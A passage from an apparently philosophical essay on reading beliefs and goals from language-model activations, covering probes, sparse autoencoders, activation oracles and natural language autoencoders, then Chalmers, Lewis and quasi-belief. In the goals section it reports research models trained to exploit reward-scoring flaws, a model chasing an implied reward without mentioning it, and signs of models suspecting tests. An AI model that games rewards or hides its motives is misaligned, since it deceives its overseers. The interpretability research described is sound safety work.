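The probe therefore classifies the proposition "The budget is in the archive folder" as true, with a confidence of 0.73. If the probe is well calibrated, about 73 of every 100 recordings with this score came from listings where the budget was in the archive folder.

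This number describes how well one can guess the label from these two activations, not the model's credence, and a researcher can change it without touching the model. Training the probe with a stronger penalty on large weights might have given *w* = (0.5, 0.25) and a bias of −0.25. That probe draws the line between true and false in the same place, but its score for the same activations is 0.5 and its confidence about 0.62. Training a different probe can't have changed the model's credence. The model might be quite certain where the file is, and store the location mostly in activations that the probe doesn't read. To treat 0.73 as a credence, we would need evidence that it guides the model's choices as a credence should, for example in the bets the model accepts.

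The researcher can also edit the activations. Subtracting 1.6*w*, which is (1.6, 0.8), from *h* gives (0.4, −1.8), and the new score is

(1 × 0.4) + (0.5 × −1.8) − 0.5 = −1.

The probe's output drops to about 0.27, so it now classifies the proposition as false. We learn nothing new about the model from this drop, because subtracting *k* times *w* always lowers the score by *k* × (1² + 0.5²), or 1.25*k*, and the researcher chose *k* = 1.6 to lower it by 2. To learn about the model, they have to put the edited activations back into the network and let it finish its computation. If the model now looks for the budget in another folder, the pattern plays at least part of the role of a belief about where the file is. If it opens the archive folder as before, the pattern carried the information, but the model relied on something else to choose the folder. The researcher should also try random edits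 of the same size, since a large enough change to the activations in any direction may disrupt the model's behaviour.

Millière and Buckner make the same point about grammar. A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about whether a noun is singular or plural, but not that the model uses this information. When researchers erased it, the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which is much better evidence that the model had used it.

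### Game boards, the Eiffel Tower and where Greg lives

The best-known early case of probing and editing together involves the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2023), trained a network to continue lists of Othello moves. They then trained probes to read the state of the board from the network's activations, and the probes could distinguish, for example, boards with a black tile on square e4 from boards without one. When the researchers edited the activations so that a probe would read that tile as white, the network made moves that suited a board with a white tile there. Chalmers takes this to strengthen the case that the network has an attitude whose content is the state of the board. That seems right, though researchers always know the true state of an Othello board, which helps them label the training data. Labeling is much harder for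 a probe about the economy or a user's intentions, and a probe that seems to detect truth in general may have picked up something that merely correlates with truth.

The original team needed a fairly complicated probe to read the board accurately. In a follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a simple probe, like the one above, was enough if it classified tiles as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. So the network seems to represent something closer to "my tile is on e4" than to "a black tile is on e4". Either description lets us predict the moves if we know whose turn it is, but the first fits the activations better.

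In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues started instead from how a model uses its activations. They used a method called causal tracing to look for the part of a model responsible for a particular fact. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model outputs "Paris". The researchers corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until it no longer did so, then restored the original activations a piece at a time to see which pieces brought "Paris" back. Suppose the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when they corrupt the activations, and rises to 0.6 when they restore one layer. Restoring that layer has recovered 0.5 of the lost 0.8, or 62.5%. Restoring the last layer before the output naturally recovers a lot, but the researchers also found that certain activations in a middle layer were important.

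They then adjusted that middle layer so that the model output "Rome" instead. The edit also changed related answers, as changing a belief would. For example, the model advised someone who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But Chalmers notes that other researchers found the change didn't spread very far. Given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower", which should be easy for anyone who believed the tower was in Rome. The method also seems to depend on words more than concepts, since models process "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. The edit may have changed something closer to a tendency to follow one phrase with another than to a belief.

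Causal tracing examines one fact at a time, and an ordinary probe has to be trained separately for each proposition. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt partly overcame these limits by building propositions out of parts. Suppose a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in France. One probe identifies the names and another the countries, but they would find the same names and countries if Greg lived in France and Maria in Italy. A third probe therefore checks which name goes with which country. It relies on an earlier finding by Feng and Steinhardt that when a model binds two things together, their activations share values in a particular "binding subspace". The result is a list of propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

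With 100 names and 50 countries, there are 5,000 propositions about who lives where, and three probes can cover them all. But the researchers still have to choose in advance the relation and the kinds of things it relates. If the model represented Greg as planning to leave Italy, a probe for where people live would not reveal it.

### Why sparse autoencoders yield concepts more readily than propositions

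A thought logger should also find attitudes that nobody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders come closer to this because they don't need labels. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. A sparse one has a very large middle layer in which only a few units can be active for each input.

The method suits language models because of superposition. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features overlap and a single neuron takes part in many of them. The sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did this with the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Their largest autoencoder had 34 million units, of which only around 100 were active at once. Just under half of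 the units seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude started talking obsessively about the bridge. There is therefore a case on both principles that the unit represents the bridge.

Units like this correspond to concepts, and a model can't have a separate unit for every proposition. If it has concepts of 10,000 people, there are 100 million propositions of the form "*x* trusts *y*" alone, which is already more than 34 million units could cover one by one. A model must build most propositions from reusable parts, as a language builds sentences from words. A sparse autoencoder finds the parts, but a list of active units doesn't show how they combine. If the units for *Greg*, *Maria*, *Italy* and *France* are active, the list is the same whether Greg or Maria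 lives in Italy. Chalmers suggests combining sparse autoencoders with binding probes, but says that there is a long way to go.

Some units may be exceptions. One seems to respond to unsafe code, and its activation might amount to the proposition that the code is unsafe. Even then, we can't tell from the unit's label what kind of state it is. Another unit is active when the model is being sycophantic, but a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, let alone the goal of being sycophantic.

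A newer method reads out words more directly. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which words an activation disposes a model to produce, now or later. They measured how a small change to the activations at one layer changes those at the final layer, and averaged this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix *J*. Leaving out some rescaling, the scores for all the words are then

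scores = *W* × *J* × *h*,

where *h* is the activation and *W* is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for possible next tokens. The result, which they call the Jacobian lens, is a ranked list of words. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked high just before the model named its choice. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model reported that it had thought of rugby. Over fourteen categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's top five answers 88% of the time.

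They also found that activations can contain information about a concept that the model hardly uses in its reports. They split the activation pattern for a concept into a part that the lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the pattern, yet swapping it put the new concept in the top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. A researcher who relied only on a probe might well find the concept in the remainder, because most of the pattern is there, even though the remainder hardly affects what the model reports.

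The lens yields single tokens and, like the sparse autoencoder, doesn't show how its outputs combine into propositions. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to score longer phrases, but each phrase still expresses a single concept.

### From activations to sentences

Researchers can train one language model to label another's activations with propositions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a model to answer ordinary English questions about the original's activations, such as "Is this statement true?" or "What is this person's favourite food?" Each question contains a few placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the recorded activations to the copy's own activations at those positions, after its second layer.

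The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples for which they knew the right answer. Some were questions about instructions that the original model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some required the oracle to predict the words just before or after the recorded activations. The researchers then tested the oracles on 20 models that had each been trained further to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time when asked about activations from these models, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word appeared nowhere in the prompt, so the oracles can't have found it just by recovering the text that the model was reading.

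In another test they trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then showed them only a sentence giving someone's name. Oracles for three openly available models correctly named that person's favourite food, sport and so on about 14% of the time, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. The models themselves may account for some of the errors. The openly available ones answered open-ended questions about these people correctly more than 80% of the time, but did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no ones. An interpretationist might hesitate to say that such a model believes, for example, that Maria likes pizza, in which case it is unclear what the oracle should have found.

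An oracle almost always gives an answer because it was not trained to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues report that it often guesses wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with two of the three kinds of training data and proposes using better conversational examples and activations from several layers at once. The question itself may also bias the answer. For example, asking whether a model thinks the user is Russian may make the oracle more likely to answer "yes".

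Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by asking nothing. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train both to make the average error

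‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

as small as possible, where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation. They report success as a fraction. It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is always exactly right, and the autoencoders in their study reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Like a sparse autoencoder, this method passes the activation through a bottleneck, but the bottleneck is English, which can express whole propositions. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line, about a man and a carrot, ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the description already mentioned a rabbit, and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". To check the description, the researchers rewrote it so that the rabbit became a mouse, "habit" became "house" and the carrots became cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference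 between the two resulting activations to the model's own. At sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the edit worked only about half the time and some of the verse was odd.

This result is impressive because a person can state a hypothesis about the model's internal state in English and test it. The wording of the descriptions deserves less weight. Before the main training, the researchers taught the verbalizer to imitate summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked what a language model must be "thinking about" when it reads each text. Some of the references to suspecting, planning and expecting may come from those summaries.

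### Whether the sentences are true

A description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still contain falsehoods, because the training doesn't directly reward truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contained false claims about the text the model had read. When the model read a passage on Korean historical records, for example, a description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The researchers checked these claims against the text, but nobody can check a claim about what the model believes in the same way.

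They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. The two studies used different models and measures, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but neither gives any reason to expect that more training of the same kind will make the descriptions truer.

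Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found only a weak tendency for true claims to help the reconstructor rebuild the activation more than false ones do, so the reconstructor is a poor judge of whether a claim is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more exact test with 40 conversations. The true account of an activation beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent rivals containing one to four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A description can therefore identify its activation while getting details wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds that a reconstruction can depend on the wording of a false claim, so a sentence may be false even if deleting it makes the reconstruction worse.

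In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded the verbalizer directly for true claims, with a language model as the judge. They report that its claims about the text became substantially more accurate when they did this briefly at the end of training. When they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which is an easy way to avoid saying anything false.

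They also found evidence that the descriptions contain information the model can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, to estimate when a passage was written, how old a blogger was, or what an essay writer's native language was. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The model may use this information to predict the next word without being able to use it to answer a question. If so, the information is hard to call a belief about the writer's age in the full sense, because it lacks part of a belief's usual role.

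The descriptions were less useful for working out what a model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing gave the model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and tried to tell from the descriptions whether the hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about such counterfactuals. If so, reading activations is a poor substitute for rerunning the model without the hint. This matters for attributing beliefs because what a system would do in other circumstances is a large part of believing something.

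### Goals, plans and credences

Most of the older methods look for belief-like states because training examples for them are easier to label. To train a probe for "The budget is in the archive folder", a researcher can label each example by checking the folder, but training one for "I want the budget to be in the archive folder" would require already knowing what the model wants. The newer methods can also find other attitudes, because the descriptions they produce can mention a goal or a plan that nobody has labelled.

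The rhyme is the clearest example of something like an intention, since the model represents a word before writing it and editing that representation changes what it writes. There is also evidence that a model can entertain something without believing it. Gurnee and colleagues told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. The lens gave "orange" as the top word, along with words such as "imagine" and "thinking" at other layers. "Imagine" and "thinking" concern the attitude and not just its content, though a list of words doesn't establish that the model is imagining an orange.

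Most of the evidence about goals comes from models that researchers trained to have particular goals. Karvonen and colleagues used their oracle to detect that one of the secret-keeping models was trying to get the user to guess a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the programs that score models' answers during training, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. Descriptions of its activations linked such behaviour to flaws in those scoring programs. In both cases the researchers knew what they should find, so these are good tests of the methods but weaker evidence about goals that nobody intended.

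Another of their experiments shows how hard it is to separate a belief from a desire. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while a line of code in its instructions implied that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation and steered the model to match. It gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. They take this as evidence that the description captures a belief about which numbers earn rewards. But the edit could change the model's choice only if the model also tended to seek rewards or avoid penalties, and the researchers assumed that tendency rather than reading it from the activations. Ramsey faced the same difficulty when inferring beliefs from bets. The behaviour was also fragile, and the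 researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

None of these methods measures a credence or a utility. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closest when they used descriptions to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested. The signs became more common when they steered the model towards that suspicion, and tended to become less common when they made the tests more realistic. But they warn that finding signs in 20% of transcripts doesn't mean the model has a credence of 0.2 that it is being tested. They counted a transcript if the description of any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens showed the suspicion, so they could have raised the percentage without changing the model by choosing 100 tokens instead.

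## What Chalmers says about the line between the two

In the paper that named propositional interpretability, Chalmers treats interpretationism as one of the programme's forerunners and as one of several theories of what gives a state its content, rather than as a rival. To work out where he would draw a line between the two, one has to read that paper alongside a 2021 paper on interpretationism and a later one in which he defines a kind of belief by behaviour alone, and the three don't fit together perfectly.

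### Behaviour inside the programme

Chalmers defines propositional interpretability as interpreting a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of propositional attitudes. Tsvetkov, who examines the programme's prospects, describes it as explaining a network's computational states in these terms. Most of the methods Chalmers reviews work on activations, but he also recognises *behavioural interpretability*, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs. His example, in a footnote, is work that applies the representation theorems of decision theory. The experiment in which Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to models' choices matches that description, and Smolin and Wilder's work on credences matches it nearly as well. Utilities and credences are propositional attitudes, so by Chalmers's definitions an interpretationist who does this sort of fitting is already doing propositional interpretability.

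One of the four methods he reviews, chain of thought, also uses only the system's output. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are already sentences, so nobody has to decode them, and in the best case they could serve as a thought log. But models' explanations of their own reasoning are often false, and a chain of thought probably omits many of the attitudes that matter. If a system doesn't normally reason this way, a chain of thought we make it produce plays no part in its reasoning and is even less trustworthy.

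Behaviour also matters to what an attitude is, not just to how we detect one. Chalmers expects AI systems to obey at least some version of the principle that a system will do what it believes will bring about what it desires. He calls this principle plausibly constitutive of belief and desire, so a state that had nothing to do with it would be neither. An interpretationist would agree that a pattern of activations isn't a belief if it makes no difference to what the model would do, even if a probe can accurately read the budget file's location from it.

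### Lewis's problem about Karl

Chalmers traces his programme back through Lewis's problem about Karl, which Lewis summed up as "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest". The rest consists of Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed both in our language and in his, and the truth conditions of his sentences. His language may turn out to be ours, but we can't assume so at the start.

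Lewis proposed six constraints that a solution should meet:

- *Charity*: Karl believes and desires what we would in his place, given the evidence he has had over his life. Lewis supposes that Karl shares our way of learning from evidence and our most basic values.
- *Rationalization*: Karl's beliefs and desires make sense of his behaviour. If his arm goes up, they should make this a good moment for it to go up.
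- *Truthfulness*: Karl's attitudes are those of someone who takes part in a convention of speaking truthfully in his language.
- *Generativity*: the meanings of his sentences follow from reasonably simple and uniform rules.
- *Manifestation*: his beliefs, as he would express them, normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- *Triangle*: his attitudes come out the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

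Suppose Karl is at a bus stop when a bus comes into view. In his experience, buses stop for people who raise an arm. He says "Der Bus kommt" to a friend and raises his arm. By Charity, he believes that a bus is coming and that it will stop if he signals. By Rationalization, he wants to board it, because otherwise raising his arm would be pointless. If he is a truthful speaker who wanted his friend to know about the bus, "Der Bus kommt" is probably true when the bus is coming. Generativity supports this if the same meaning for "kommt" also works in "Der Zug kommt", which he says when he sees a train. The Triangle principle then lets us state his belief in his own words.

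Lewis preferred to work from attitudes to meanings, whereas Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true. Lewis also thought that if somebody proved the constraints allowed two perfect but importantly different solutions, this would only show that we hadn't yet found all the constraints.

Chalmers suggests that a thought log could use David Lewis's standard form for attributing attitudes. An entry might record that Karl believes, to degree 0.9, at noon on Saturday, the proposition that "The bus is coming" expresses in our language in this context. Chalmers would also include attitudes other than belief and desire, and would invent new notation for propositions that neither our language nor the system's can express.

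### Behavioural, physical and computational interpretation

Chalmers distinguishes three versions of the task by which facts the interpreter may use. Behavioural interpretation, which he attributes to Davidson, uses only behaviour. Physical interpretation, which he attributes to Lewis, uses all the physical facts. Computational interpretation, which arose with AI, uses the computational facts about a system and relevant facts about its environment. He classes Davidson's project, Quine's earlier radical translation and Dennett's later intentional stance as broadly behaviourist. These programmes, he writes, "have gradually fallen out of favor", and programmes like Lewis's have replaced them.

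Chalmers doesn't argue for that claim there. It is probably right about the philosophy of mind as a whole, but interpretationism has had something of a revival. Curry defends it for people, and Lederman, Mahowald and Goldstein have used it to ask whether language models have attitudes.

The three kinds of interpretation also overlap. On most views, the physical facts about a computer determine which computation it is running, and the computation determines how it would respond to any input. Someone doing computational interpretation therefore also has the behavioural evidence, including evidence about situations that will never arise. The additional facts might rule out interpretations that fit the behaviour, but only if we have a principle that links internal states to attitudes, and Chalmers leaves open which principle that should be. He also gives no rule for cases in which the behaviour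 favours one attribution and the activations favour another.

Chalmers's classification concerns evidence, so it doesn't depend on the dispute about what makes an attribution true. That is probably why he could put all three on one line without choosing between interpretationism and representationalism.

### Is Lewis an interpretationist, and was Dennett a behaviourist?

In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism* (2021), Chalmers listed Lewis with Ramsey, Quine, Davidson and Dennett as philosophers who start with agents and their behaviour, but in 2025 he contrasted Lewis's approach with the behaviourist ones. The 2021 grouping is common, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* also covers Lewis alongside Quine, Davidson and Dennett.

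It is also closer to how Lewis's method works. To apply Charity, we need to know what evidence Karl has received, and to apply Rationalization and Manifestation, we need to know how he behaves and what he is disposed to say. None of the six constraints is about his brain, so they would assign the same attitudes to a second Karl with the same history of evidence and the same dispositions but completely different machinery in his head. An interpreter who knew all about the machinery would use that knowledge only to work out what each Karl would do. The method is therefore interpretationist, even though the interpreter starts with all the physical facts.

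Lewis's wider theory gives more weight to inner states, because he was a functionalist who identified mental states with whatever inner states play the right causal roles. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) also conceded that he had stated the problem "in an unduly individualistic way". Karl is not a unique being, so facts about others of his kind matter too. Someone's inner state could then count as a certain belief because of what such states usually do in other people, even if it does something odd in him. An interpreter who fitted attitudes to this person's own behaviour would get him wrong. So Lewis's 1974 method is interpretationist, but his wider theory mixes interpretationism with functionalism. It is unclear what a language model's "kind" would be. It could be the copies that share its weights or all models with the same design, and a state might usually have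 one effect in the first group and another in the second.

The label "behaviourist" fits Quine best. Davidson's interpreter starts from evidence about which sentences a speaker holds true, and holding a sentence true is already an attitude, so this evidence is not just sounds and movements. Chalmers notes that Ramsey took certain preferences for granted before solving for credences and utilities.

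Dennett is a harder case. Traditional philosophical behaviourists tried to define each mental state by the behaviour it disposes someone to. Dennett thought this couldn't be done one belief at a time, because what people do about a belief depends on everything else they believe and want. He was also interested in what goes on inside a system. *True Believers* argues that once the intentional strategy works on a system, we go on to interpret some of its internal states as representations, and that only their role in regulating its behaviour could make them representations. A researcher who edits activations and watches what changes could accept all of this.

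But for Dennett, a system is a believer because the intentional strategy works on it, and what we find inside explains why it works. It would still be a believer if we found nothing inside resembling a stored sentence. "Broadly behaviourist" is therefore a fair description of his criterion for belief, but it gives a poor idea of what he thought was worth investigating.

### When an interpretationist looks inside

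Chalmers's 2021 paper discusses *The Metaphysics of Representation* by Robbie Williams, who defends a version of interpretationism that takes internal states into account. Ned Block imagined a giant look-up table that had all our behavioural dispositions but, it seems, none of our beliefs. Williams has the familiar reason that an interpretationist must put some condition on internal states to avoid attributing beliefs to the table. He assumes that people think in structured inner symbols, at least as a matter of fact, and assigns each symbol whatever content makes the thinker most rational.

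Chalmers asks whether this is still interpretationism or has become *inferentialism*, the view that a mental symbol has its content because of the inferences it takes part in. Suppose a system has an inner symbol #. It infers A and infers B from "A # B", and it infers "A # B" from A and B together. If # means "and", all three inferences are valid. If it means "or", the inferences from "A # B" to A and to B are invalid. An inferentialist concludes that # means "and" because this makes the key inferences valid. Williams gets the same result because the system would be less rational if # meant "or". The inferentialist usually considers particular inferences, while Williams considers the rationality of the whole subject. Chalmers thinks this difference is small, and he prefers inferentialism.

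If Chalmers is right, there is no sharp boundary between interpreting a system and reading its internal states. An interpretationist who wants to exclude the look-up table has to study how one internal state leads to another, as interpretability researchers do when they edit a layer and follow the effects. The two may still disagree about why rationality matters. Williams holds that it determines what the symbols mean, while a researcher with a different theory of content might use it only to check a reading of the activations.

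Chalmers's theory has two tiers. Some symbols get their content from perception or something similar, and others get theirs from inferential links to those symbols and to one another. He uses this to explain how someone whose senses reach only 100 metres can think about an object 200 metres away. Perception gives the person a concept of things being one metre apart, and they can build the thought from that concept and a number, or by chaining shorter distances together. Like the many theorists who think neither information nor use is enough alone, he combines the two. According to a footnote in the 2025 paper, his theory relies mostly on something like information for perception and mostly on inferential role for thought.

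He would also ask for less charity than Lewis did. In the 2021 paper, he says that we can easily imagine an entirely amoral agent, and almost as easily one that draws the wrong lessons from experience. It is much harder to imagine an agent that rejects simple deductions, such as inferring B from A and "if A then B", or one that acts against its own ends. So he doubts that having beliefs and desires requires moral or inductive good sense. This seems a useful correction for interpreting AI systems. Lewis assumed that Karl shares our basic values, and an interpreter who assumed the same about an AI system would find it hard to discover that it doesn't.

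*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies the old worry about indeterminacy to thought logging. It argues that if propositional interpretability belongs to the interpretationist tradition, several incompatible sets of attitudes may satisfy every constraint equally well. The contents of a thought log would then depend partly on the choices of whoever built the logger. The abstract proposes either giving up interpretationism or justifying much stricter constraints. Chalmers doesn't have to give up interpretationism, since his programme isn't committed to it. But he grants that theories based on use often leave content indeterminate, so he too needs further constraints, and he hopes to get some of them from information.

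### Generalized attitudes and quasi-beliefs

Chalmers has introduced two sets of terms for discussing what AI systems believe without first deciding whether they have minds. The generalized propositional attitudes of the 2025 paper are broader than ordinary ones in two ways. The system need not have a mind, as with the thermostat, and the content need not resemble a sentence. The content of a mouse's map-like representation of places, for example, may be a spatial layout or a set of possible worlds. Chalmers calls the study of such states non-mentalistic interpretability. He also sees a place for mentalistic interpretability, which would help determine whether AI systems have genuine beliefs and desires. He expects the dispute over whether they do to be partly verbal, because there are several notions close to what we call belief. He admits that defining the generalized attitudes precisely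 will take some work.

Chalmers defines *quasi-belief* more exactly in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, which Congdon (2025) quotes and criticises in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. A system quasi-believes a proposition if someone using "an appropriate interpretation scheme" could make sense of its behaviour by attributing that belief to it. Quasi-desire works the same way. Interpretationists define belief itself in exactly these terms, but Chalmers is only stipulating what "quasi-belief" means, and he takes no position on whether anything with a quasi-belief really believes it. He calls this view quasi-interpretivism. It is supposed to provide many of the benefits of interpretationism while avoiding the objection, shared by most philosophers, that being interpretable in this way isn't enough for belief.

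Attributing quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires is mainly useful for prediction. If a language model quasi-believes that a certain solution would be the most helpful one, and quasi-desires to be as helpful as it can, then other things being equal it will give that solution. We can make this prediction without deciding whether the model believes anything. Chalmers warns that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. Even a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner can have them if it has a map, because its behaviour lets us interpret it as believing that the apartment occupies a certain space and wanting to traverse it.

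Quasi-believers may also have real beliefs. The abstract of a talk Chalmers was due to give in May 2026, in Bay Area Science's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2026), describes the models we interact with as "at least quasi-agents". It also includes the question of whether they have genuine minds, and "at least" leaves room for the answer to be yes.

### A behavioural definition in a programme that looks inside

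Quasi-belief is defined purely by behaviour, while propositional interpretability mainly uses internal evidence. The two are compatible because activations help to predict behaviour nobody has observed, which is also why an interpretationist can use them. If researchers have watched the budget model in only twenty situations, but find an activation pattern that controls which folder it opens, they can predict what it would do in thousands more. Those predictions are evidence for the quasi-belief.

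But internal evidence could never override the complete pattern of behaviour. Block's look-up table would have a full set of quasi-beliefs, and a researcher who opened it and found only a list of answers would have no reason to stop attributing any of them. Whether the table really believes anything is a separate question for mentalistic interpretability.

It is also unclear how much a quasi-belief explains. Chalmers says that quasi-beliefs can play some of the roles that beliefs play in explaining behaviour. They support predictions, and they can reveal a pattern that nobody would notice in a table of weights. But saying that the model was interpretable as believing the budget was in the archive folder doesn't identify what caused it to open the folder, though the activation pattern might. This matters for thought logging because Chalmers would like a log to include the mechanisms responsible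 for each attitude, and a quasi-belief may have no mechanism of its own. Quasi-beliefs are probably what we want for a first survey of what a system seems to believe, but a log meant to show why the system acted would need something closer to the representationalist's inner states.

A further difficulty is deciding what counts as "an appropriate interpretation scheme". We could also interpret the model that emailed the budget as trying to send the holiday schedule and being wrong about what was in the file. If a scheme allowed both this and the ordinary interpretation, the model would quasi-believe two incompatible things about the file. If the scheme counted only what all acceptable interpretations share, the model would quasi-believe neither. A scheme that includes charity would rule out the holiday schedule interpretation, so the old disputes about charity recur as disputes about which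 scheme is appropriate.

### Does "quasi-" hide too much?

Congdon finds the terms useful for discussing language models, but he objects that they apply too easily to be informative. He says ELIZA could count as quasi-desiring to know more about the person typing, yet the difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't feel like a matter of degree. But ELIZA's replies soon stop fitting any sensible set of attitudes, so a demanding scheme might give it no quasi-desires at all. The Roomba is a better example for Congdon, because its behaviour fits its few quasi-beliefs quite well. Chalmers can say that a language model has far more quasi-beliefs, on far more subjects. However, if the important difference is one of kind, counting quasi-beliefs won't reveal it.

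Congdon also objects that a model's quasi-beliefs "invert instantly" if he tells it to act as a villain. He doubts that something so easily displaced is a psychological state, and would call it a prediction that depends heavily on context. He suggests we say that models predict and steer rather than believe and desire.

Chalmers replies to this kind of objection in his paper. "A core of consistency is enough for interpretation to get a grip", he writes, although a model will be too inconsistent on some subjects to have quasi-beliefs about them. In the 2025 paper, he made a similar point about ordinary belief. If a model's verdict on some question depends on the prompt, it probably makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. He compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, when a person neither quite believes something nor quite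 fails to.

Whether there is such a core is partly an empirical question, and Smolin and Wilder's experiments bear on it. They consider a model that gives an event a probability of 60% but turns down a bet on it at 2 to 1. At those odds a £1 stake wins £2, so by the model's estimate the bet is worth 0.6 × £2 − 0.4 × £1, or £0.80, and a model maximizing its expected winnings should take it. They found that inconsistencies of this general kind were much rarer in the most capable models. In weaker models, answers to differently framed questions sometimes still reflected one hidden credence, but on scales that didn't match. Such a model might always rank patients the same way by how likely they are to be ill, but order tests at the wrong threshold when someone describes the decision as a bet. An interpreter could still recover a core from its answers, though not by taking each one at face value.

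This is good evidence for Chalmers's reply, but the experiments don't test Congdon's villain, because the prompts changed what the model had to decide and not its character. In the villain's case, the right interpretation depends largely on what happens when the role ends. A human actor can say dreadful things on stage without changing her mind. If the model gives its old answers as soon as someone asks it to step out of the role, the villain's speeches were a poor guide to its quasi-beliefs. If it can't step out of the role, we should either attribute the new quasi-beliefs to that conversation or conclude that the model as a whole has none on the subject.

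Another complaint is that the prefix "quasi-" makes a model's states sound like slightly weaker versions of human ones. People who hear that a model quasi-believes the budget is in the archive folder may assume it will do everything a person with that belief would do. But the model may open the right folder every time and still name a different one when someone asks where the budget is. On this view, we should describe what the model does in each setting and expect it to differ somewhere from a human believer.

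One reply is that Chalmers's definition only requires the attribution to fit the behaviour, and the attribution doesn't fit very well when a model opens one folder and names another. The definition therefore gives us a reason to investigate the mismatch. The complaint is more convincing as a warning about how people will use the word. A researcher who attributes a quasi-belief after watching only which folder the model opens has evidence only about that setting, and should say so.

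## What behaviour alone leaves unsettled

Watching a system in more settings can make an attribution safer, but some questions would stay open even if researchers could watch it in every setting. The simplest case is the agent that was indifferent between £6 for sure and a bet paying £10 if it rains.

### Two readings of the same bets

If a pound is worth the same to the agent in any weather, its credence in rain is 0.6. But perhaps its credence is only 0.5 and a pound is worth 1.5 times as much to it in the rain, when it needs a taxi home. Then £6 for sure scores

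0.5 × (1.5 × 6) + 0.5 × 6 = 7.5,

and the bet scores

0.5 × (1.5 × 10) + 0.5 × 0 = 7.5.

The agent should again be indifferent, so its choice fits both readings.

Further bets in money don't help decide between the two readings. Any such bet pays some amount *r* if it rains and *d* if it stays dry. Its score is 0.6*r* + 0.4*d* on the first reading and 0.75*r* + 0.5*d* on the second, which is 1.25 times as much, so any two bets rank in the same order on both readings. Adding a coin toss to the bets replaces *r* and *d* with averages, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

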